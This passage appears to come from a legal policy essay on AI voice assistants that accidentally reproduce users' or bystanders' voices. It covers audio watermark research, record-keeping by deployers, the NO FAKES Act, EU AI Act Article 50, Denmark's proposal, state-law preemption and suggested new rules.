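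Newer watermarks survive processing by audio codecs better. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that after four passes through a different codec, a detector found the AudioSeal watermark in 11.2 percent of clips and a new watermark, DeltaMark, in 89.3 percent. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that a watermark's resistance to unfamiliar codecs depends on which codec the developer used in training.

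Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, built the watermark into Moshi's choice of tokens. A secret key assigns a plus or minus sign, b, to each moment of speech, and every token i has a fixed value, g(i). Before the model picks a token, the system adjusts that token's score:

new score = old score + δ × b × g(i)

Here δ sets the strength of the watermark. The model becomes slightly more likely to choose high-value tokens at plus moments and low-value tokens at minus moments. The detector converts the finished audio back into tokens and checks whether their values follow the key. Some tokens change during that conversion, so the researchers gave similar values to tokens that often replace one another. They set the detector to flag at most 1 percent of unmarked speech. After eight passes through Moshi's codec, it still found the watermark in 80.7 percent of answers,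 compared with 8.3 percent for an older method.

The failures matter more to Ana than the average. Almost all the misses on untouched audio, and 72 of the 116 misses after eight passes, came from answers of four seconds or less. Cropping the audio or changing its speed also removed most of the watermark. If a customer sent only the four seconds in Ana's voice, that would be the hardest kind of clip to verify. Keeping the whole call makes detection easier, but a positive result might then come from the rest of the assistant's speech and prove nothing about those four seconds.

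Défossez and colleagues also considered audio matching, in which the company that runs the model keeps a searchable index of the audio it generates. An index could link the disputed seconds to a particular session, which a watermark may not do. But only someone with access to the company's system can create or search the index, so Ana would need the company's cooperation or a court order.

### Records that show reasonable care

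A safeguard helps in court only if the company can prove that it was working. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, argues that the voiceprint suits raise a practical question for companies, which is whether they can show how a person's voice entered, moved through and left their systems. For an accidental copy, the company would need at least these records:

| Record | What it should contain |
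|---|---|
| Test report | Model version; number and types of clips; languages, noise and interruptions; alarm threshold; misses and false alarms |
| Session log | Whether the check was running; similarity scores; time of any alarm; how much audio played before the block |
| Incident report | What the assistant said, whose voice it resembled, who heard it, whom the company told and what it changed |
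| Deletion record | What the company deleted and when, whether its suppliers did the same, and whether anyone had used the audio for training |

The test report has to cover the current version of the product. If the developer has updated the model, changed the alarm threshold or added a language since last year, then last year's perfect recall was measured on a different system. The developer should repeat the tests and keep both sets of results, including the bad ones. A report that shows a fault and the decision to delay a launch is better evidence of care than a record of only successful tests.

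Session logs should record the events around the sound without keeping every conversation. For example, using invented figures, a log could show that similarity to the preset voice fell from 0.93 to 0.41 at 10:42, that the alarm came 1.8 seconds later, and that the customer's line was open. Together with the isolated clip, these details would be enough to reconstruct the incident. A log that showed only "conversation ended" would not show whether the customer had heard anything.

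When an alarm or a complaint arrives, someone at the deployer should listen to the clip, find out who heard it and correct any false impression it created. The deployer should then send the developer the model version and the log, because the same fault may affect other deployers. If the GDPR applies, the incident report should also record when the company became aware of the event and why it did or did not notify the regulator. Several similar reports within a month may justify switching off voice replies until the developer finds the cause.

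A developer should log each deletion, because an empty folder could mean either that the company deleted recordings to protect privacy or that it lost evidence. The log should identify the session and the date without preserving the voice. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so it should stop the routine deletion of Ana's clip once she complains. It can keep that clip in restricted storage and continue deleting everyone else's recordings on schedule.

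## What current proposals would change and what they leave open

Legislators have begun writing rules for synthetic voices, mostly with scams, fake songs and sexual deepfakes in mind. The four seconds in Ana's voice would count as a fake under some of these proposals, but few would give her a claim, because they mainly regulate what people publish. An accidental copy is usually brief and private, and the company that made it may not know it exists.

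### What the NO FAKES Act would cover

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. Sixteen senators, eight from each party, sponsored the latest version in May 2026, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the text with its own version, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which it reported on 24 June.

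The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation". It must also be "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual" and appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which that person did not perform. The copy of Ana's voice fits this definition fairly well. A computer generated it, she never spoke the words, and a live call is a transmission even if nobody records it. The bill protects everyone, famous or not, and does not require the replica to advertise or sell anything, which removes two of the obstacles Ana faces under existing publicity law.

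A company would be liable only for making a replica public without permission or supplying a product built to imitate particular people, not for creating a replica.

The publication rule covers "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" and "otherwise making available to the public". The word "otherwise" implies that everything earlier in the list also reaches the public, so a copy that only Ana hears is almost certainly outside the bill, whether the voice is hers or Ben's. One customer on a private call is probably not the public either, but posting a recording of the call online would make it available to the public. Ana could argue against this reading that the first "public" describes only display, so that a private transmission would count too.

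A general assistant would also fall outside the product rule, as it would Tennessee's rule on tools, because its main purpose is conversation. The product rule covers products that are "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", that have little other commercial purpose, or that their makers promote for that use. Even a cloning service that can imitate anybody could argue that it was not designed to replicate any identified person.

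Under the bill, a company whose product falls outside the product rule would not be liable for other people's replicas merely because it supplied the product. This safe harbour would cover a developer that rents out a general speech model. A deployer would claim the same protection, but Ana could answer that the deployer did more than supply a product, since its own service transmitted the copy.

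### Knowledge and short copies

Ana would also have to prove that the company actually knew the material was an unauthorised replica, or wilfully avoided finding out. The knowledge must concern the particular material, as it probably must under California's section 3344. A general warning in a system card would therefore not be enough, nor would an alarm from a classifier that detects only that the voice is not the preset one.

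Under the bill, voluntarily using a tool to remove or disable access to content does not by itself establish knowledge. A company could therefore argue that running a classifier did not increase its risk. Switching off a working classifier to avoid learning about copies would look like wilful avoidance.

If the company learns of the copy, it can usually still avoid liability by removing the material, or access to it, as soon as it feasibly can. Platforms that host users' uploads have a separate procedure, based on notices sent to a registered agent. The ordinary knowledge rule would apply to Ana's copy because it comes from the assistant, not from an upload.

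The bill also excludes any use that is "fleeting or negligible". Four seconds in a long call are fleeting, and a use need only meet one of the two conditions, so a company could rely on the exclusion even if the assistant agreed to an expensive deal in that time. Ana would have to argue that the deal made the use more than fleeting.

The committee added an exception under which a company would not be liable for a purely coincidental resemblance if the person had no public recognition or the voice had no commercial value. This would defeat Ana's claim if a stranger's assistant happened to produce a voice like hers. The exception would not apply if the model had learned her voice from recordings, because the resemblance would not be coincidental.

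### What Ana could recover, and what would happen to state law

The bill would help Ana most if the company kept playing the clip at public product demonstrations after she complained, because the company would then know about the copy.

A plaintiff could recover $25,000 for each work containing the replica, or $5,000 if the defendant was an individual, without proving any financial loss. If her actual damages and the defendant's profits came to more, she could claim those instead. If she won, she would also recover reasonable lawyers' fees, and the court could add punitive damages for wilful violations.

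A company that played one clip 40 times would still normally owe $25,000, because the bill sets damages per work. An online service that had made no good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures would instead owe $5,000 per transmission, or $200,000 in this example, with a maximum of $750,000 per work.

Ana would have three years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the violation. That would give her much more time than New York's one-year limit, especially if her voice appeared in sessions she didn't know about.

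A living adult's licence would have to be in writing, be signed by that person, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and last no more than ten years, so a vague line in the deployer's terms would not be enough. A disclaimer that AI had produced the voice would not be a defence.

The bill would preempt state law only in part. It would override state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness against digital replicas "in an expressive work", which a sales call is unlikely to be. It would also preserve digital-replica claims that were available under state law on 2 January 2025, including those under Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the Illinois amendment that took effect the day before. BIPA should also survive, because it regulates the collection of voiceprints rather than the use of replicas.

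The Act would not help Ana with a copy made today, because it would take effect 180 days after becoming law and apply only to conduct after that date.

### Support, objections and a blocked vote

The sponsors' main argument is that everyone needs this protection, since cloning no longer requires a famous voice or an expensive studio. Senator Chris Coons said people should own their voices whether they are "Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*). The senators also presented the bill as a defence against scammers when they introduced it (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). A companion bill is before the House (Office of Representative María Elvira Salazar, *Salazar, Dean,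 Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

Record companies want a national right that they can enforce alongside their artists. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from their trade association, the RIAA, cites support from several industries and from the White House's legislative framework for AI. OpenAI has also backed the bill, which is less surprising given the safe harbour for general products.

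Critics object mainly to the removal system for online platforms. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the privacy harms that replicas cause. A platform that receives a notice can avoid liability by removing the material, so it has a reason to remove lawful satire along with fraud. Sites built around user uploads must also remove matching copies posted later, and automated matching cannot distinguish between someone using a clip to deceive people and someone posting it to criticise it.

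The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, and it penalises knowingly false notices with at least $25,000. These speech protections would be less useful to someone who has no lawyer and whose video is removed overnight. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that three Republicans raised free-speech concerns in committee, and that Ted Cruz questioned whether the bill protects parody well enough. It also reports the EFF's concern that performers could sign away too much control to studios and labels.

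These objections to the notice system are serious, but they have little to do with accidental copying, because nobody intends to express anything when an assistant changes voice by mistake. Congress could protect satire more strongly without weakening a rule for assistants.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026; Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can stop. Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies partly on Politico's reporting, he asked whether the bill could apply to AI images that President Trump shares or satire from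 The Onion. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

Cruz's objection prevented the Senate from passing the bill by unanimous consent. The Senate could still debate it and hold an ordinary vote, but that takes floor time and normally 60 votes to end debate. As of early December, the bill still appears to be pending. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it a fourth time.

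### The Copyright Office's recommendations

Much of the bill's approach matches the US Copyright Office's July 2024 report on digital replicas. The Office concluded that existing law left too many gaps and recommended a federal right for everyone, not only celebrities. Its proposed definition covers material digitally created or manipulated to "realistically but falsely depict an individual". The voice in Ana's clip would qualify, since it falsely depicts her as having spoken.

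The Office also recommended liability for distributing a replica or making it available, but not for creating it. A claimant would have to prove that the defendant had actual knowledge both that the material was a replica of a particular person and that the person had not authorised it. If the company did not know about the copy, Ana would therefore face the same obstacles as under the Senate bill.

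The Office was more cautious than the Senate on state law, recommending a federal minimum that left states free to give stronger protection. It also favoured fixed damages, so that people who could not prove a financial loss could still afford to sue. These remain recommendations to Congress, so Ana could not base a claim on them.

The distinction between making a replica and distributing it is sensible when a person experiments with a cloning program at home. It works less well for an assistant, because the company makes the copy and the person copied may be the only one who hears it. A law that draws this distinction would not hold the company liable in the cases where the affected person is most likely to notice the copy.

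### The EU's transparency rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers accidental copies better than the US proposals do because several of its duties do not depend on intent. An amendment passed this year gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on marking generated content if their systems were already on the market.

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. That could include both the developer of Ana's speech model and the company that sells her the assistant. A business that uses the assistant at work, such as Ana's employer, is a "deployer".

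Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious. Ana knows because she opened the assistant herself, but a customer it calls may not, so the assistant would have to identify itself. The disclosure could still fail if the assistant then switches to Ana's voice. A customer who hears "I'm an automated assistant" and then hears Ana's voice agreeing to a price could reasonably think that Ana has joined the call.

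Providers must also mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. This duty covers speech in both the preset voice and Ana's, so it applies to all four variants. Like existing watermarks, the mark would give Ana evidence but would not prevent the copy.

A separate disclosure rule covers deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people or things and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. The definition best fits the customer's variant, and perhaps Ben's, because Ana might believe Ben had spoken behind her. Ana is unlikely to be deceived by her own voice, because she knows she said nothing.

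The business using the assistant must disclose a deepfake no later than when someone first encounters it. That deadline is almost impossible to meet when the assistant copies a voice by accident, because a message sent after the classifier flags the copy would come too late. The business would have to prevent the copy or give a notice at the start that covered every voice on the line.

A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives them no compensation, so Ana would still have to seek it under the GDPR.

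The European Commission has also organised a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content, to help companies show that they comply. It published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026 and planned to release the final version around the middle of 2026. The drafts favour combining several methods, such as attaching signed information to a file and embedding a watermark in the sound, because any one method can fail. They also ask companies to provide tools for checking content and propose spoken disclaimers for audio deepfakes. They do not set a test for whether an assistant has kept to its approved voice, so a company could mark all its audio properly and still let the assistant copy its users' voices.

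### Denmark's proposed right over imitations

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a right against digital imitations to the country's copyright law. Anyone, including people with no artistic career, could object when somebody made a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their voice or other personal characteristics available to the public without consent. The right would last until 50 years after death and have exceptions for satire, parody and social criticism. Performers would receive separate protection against imitations of their performances.

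The Danish government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but parliament may not have passed the bill. A person in Denmark would need to confirm that the right was in force, and in what form, before relying on it.

The Danish proposal would do little for Ana if nobody else heard the copy of her voice because, like the Senate bill, it concerns imitations that reach the public. It is designed mainly to get deepfakes taken down, and leaves compensation to Denmark's ordinary rules. A removal order is of little use once the sound has ended. The proposal would help her more if a customer posted the call online, because she could demand its removal without showing that her voice was famous or that anyone had used it to sell something.

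| Variant | NO FAKES Act | Copyright Office's recommendations | AI Act, Article 50 | Danish proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | Not covered | Not covered | The audio must carry a mark | Not covered |
| Customer on the line | Probably not covered, since one person heard a fleeting copy that the company did not know about | Probably not covered without knowledge | A mark, notice that the caller is an AI system and arguably a deepfake disclosure | Doubtful, since one customer may not be the public |
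| Ben's voice, heard by Ana | Not covered | Not covered | A mark and arguably a deepfake disclosure | Not covered |
| Another session | Possible if the model repeatedly uses Ana's voice and the company knows | Possible on similar facts | A mark | Possible if the service offers the voice to the public |

### Federal moves against state AI laws

Congress is considering both a new federal right and a suspension of state laws that could protect Ana. In 2025, Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. Cruz said it would not affect copyright laws such as Tennessee's, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). This did not reassure Blackburn and other Republicans, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

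In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order's effect depends largely on whether judges accept the department's arguments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every attempt at a federal override since then, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November. EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. That is broadly right about a president acting alone, but an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has authorized it to.

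Congress clearly has the power to override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development.

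Under that description, which voice claims survive could depend on the meaning of "development". BIPA was passed in 2008 and covers fingerprint scanners as well as speech models, so it is not an AI law in the ordinary sense. But companies sued over training could argue that requiring a release for every voice in a training set regulates how they develop AI. Ana's claim would be safer, because the deployer encoded her speech while running a finished product.

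The companies' best argument for an override is that they can't easily build a different speech model for each state. Meta allegedly withheld voice and face features from Illinois and Texas, which suggests that strict local rules can deprive residents of useful products. However, overriding BIPA without replacing it would leave most Americans with no private claim over the collection of their voiceprints. The NO FAKES Act would not fill that gap, since it regulates what happens to a replica after someone makes it.

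Raw Story reports that senators also considered addressing both debates in one package, which would have combined the NO FAKES Act, an override of state AI laws and online safety rules for children. The attempt failed this year, but a future deal could give Ana a federal claim over public copies while weakening her state claim over collection. That would usually leave her worse off if the copy was accidental.

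### What the measures leave out

The table below compares the four measures with the protection that someone in Ana's or Ben's position would need.

| Need | NO FAKES Act | Copyright Office's recommendations | AI Act, Article 50 | Danish proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover private copies | No | No | Marking only | No |
| Protect unknown voices | Yes, except for coincidental resemblance | Yes | Yes, through marking and disclosure | Yes |
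| Protect bystanders | Only against public copies | Only against distributed copies | Indirectly | Only against public copies |
| Define a voiceprint for generative models | No | No | No | No |
| Require incident reports | No | No | No | No |
| Set testing standards for copying | No | No | No, only requirements for marks | No |
| Permit voice analysis for detection | No | No | No | No |
| Compensate without proof of financial loss | Yes, with fixed sums | Yes | No | No fixed sum |

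The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. An AI office assistant is not normally high-risk, and four seconds of copied speech would seldom count as a serious incident.

### Rules that could fill the gaps

For a private copy, damages would be excessive, but a duty to inform would not. The law could require deployers to send a message like the one proposed for Ana's consent flow whenever the classifier detects a wrong voice. These messages would be easy to send, but false alarms could make them useless. At the invented error rate used earlier, about 4,200 people in every 100,000 conversations would receive a mistaken warning. The best objection is that Ana heard the voice and doesn't need a message about it, but the message could prompt her to tell Ben, who did not hear the copy of his voice.

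The law needs a clearer test for when a voice that is not publicly known counts as identifiable. The Senate bill does not specify who must be able to recognise the voice, and almost nobody who does not know Ana could recognise hers. A legislature could accept recognition by friends or colleagues if the claimant also proved that the system had access to her speech. Courts already consider access and similarity together in copyright cases. Companies would have to keep better records of whose speech entered which model or session, and those records would create privacy risks. Companies would also object that many people sound alike, so any preset voice will resemble some users. The access requirement addresses much of that objection, but a company that trained on millions of voices would have had access to nearly everyone's speech.

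Ben needs a rule that does not depend on having an account. Such a rule could require deployers to discard speech that was not addressed to the assistant, keep it out of training and give bystanders a way to ask what happened to it. This would make assistants less useful in meetings, where several people may want to talk to the same device. A stronger objection is that the system may have to analyse Ben's voice to tell that he is not Ana. Regulators could reduce that problem by favouring headset microphones and push-to-talk buttons.

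Illinois could also define a voiceprint as data derived from a voice that a company can use to recognise the speaker with the means it already has. Data that a company keeps to generate new speech in that person's voice could form a separate category with its own consent rule. Temporary tokens that the company deletes after the conversation would fall into neither category. Companies would have to examine what their models retain and ask for more releases. They would object that biometric law exists to prevent identification, and that a model can reproduce a voice without identifying the speaker. This objection supports a narrow definition of a voiceprint, but it is a weak reason to leave data kept for generating speech unregulated.

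Incident reporting would let regulators see when several deployers had the same fault. Deployers could report each confirmed copy to the developer within 72 hours, and developers could send a regulator quarterly totals, with an immediate report when a copy misled an outsider. The hypothetical service that copies a user ten times a day would record 3,650 copies a year, so quarterly totals would spare the regulator thousands of separate notices. The main cost would be paying staff to listen to clips and confirm copies. Companies could fairly object that the firm with the best detector would report the most copies and look the most dangerous. Each report should therefore include how many conversations the detector checked and how many copies it missed in testing. Limiting the use of these reports as admissions in court would also encourage honesty, though the limit should not protect the underlying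 recordings.

A testing standard would give courts better evidence than a company's own claim that it had been careful. A standards body could specify the difficult conditions that a test must include and require developers to publish full test reports instead of only precision and recall. Testing would take a lot of work, since ruling out a miss rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. For 20 languages, that means 60,000 trials, or 500 hours of audio if each lasts 30 seconds, and developers would have to repeat them when the model changed. The best objection is that developers would tune their products to the test and miss the unusual conditions that cause copies in practice. Keeping some test clips secret and replacing them regularly would help.

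A detector that compares the assistant's output with the user's voice would need a narrow legal exception in Illinois. The law could let a company compute a speaker embedding without a separate release if it used the embedding only to detect copying, never attached a name to it and deleted it when the conversation ended. The state would have to pay for audits, because users could not check whether the company met these conditions. Privacy groups would probably object that exceptions for safety tend to grow. They could also point out that comparing the output with the preset voice achieves much of the same result without measuring the user. Because the second objection is persuasive, the exception should apply only if a developer can show that comparison with the preset voice misses copies.

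Finally, a person whose copied voice reached someone else could receive a fixed sum without proving a financial loss. BIPA already provides fixed sums for collecting voiceprints, but those claims can put millions of users in one class action. Paying $1,000 for each copy that an outsider heard would keep the total closer to the harm. If one in ten of the hypothetical service's 3,650 yearly copies reached an outsider, the company would owe $365,000, or about a hundredth of a cent per reply. At the Senate bill's $25,000 per copy, it would owe $9.1 million. Companies would object that a fixed payment for an accident punishes even careful developers and rewards people who suffered no harm. A lower sum for companies that had tested the product, caught the fault quickly and told the listener about the error would partly answer that objection. It would still give Ana enough reason to report what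 she heard.
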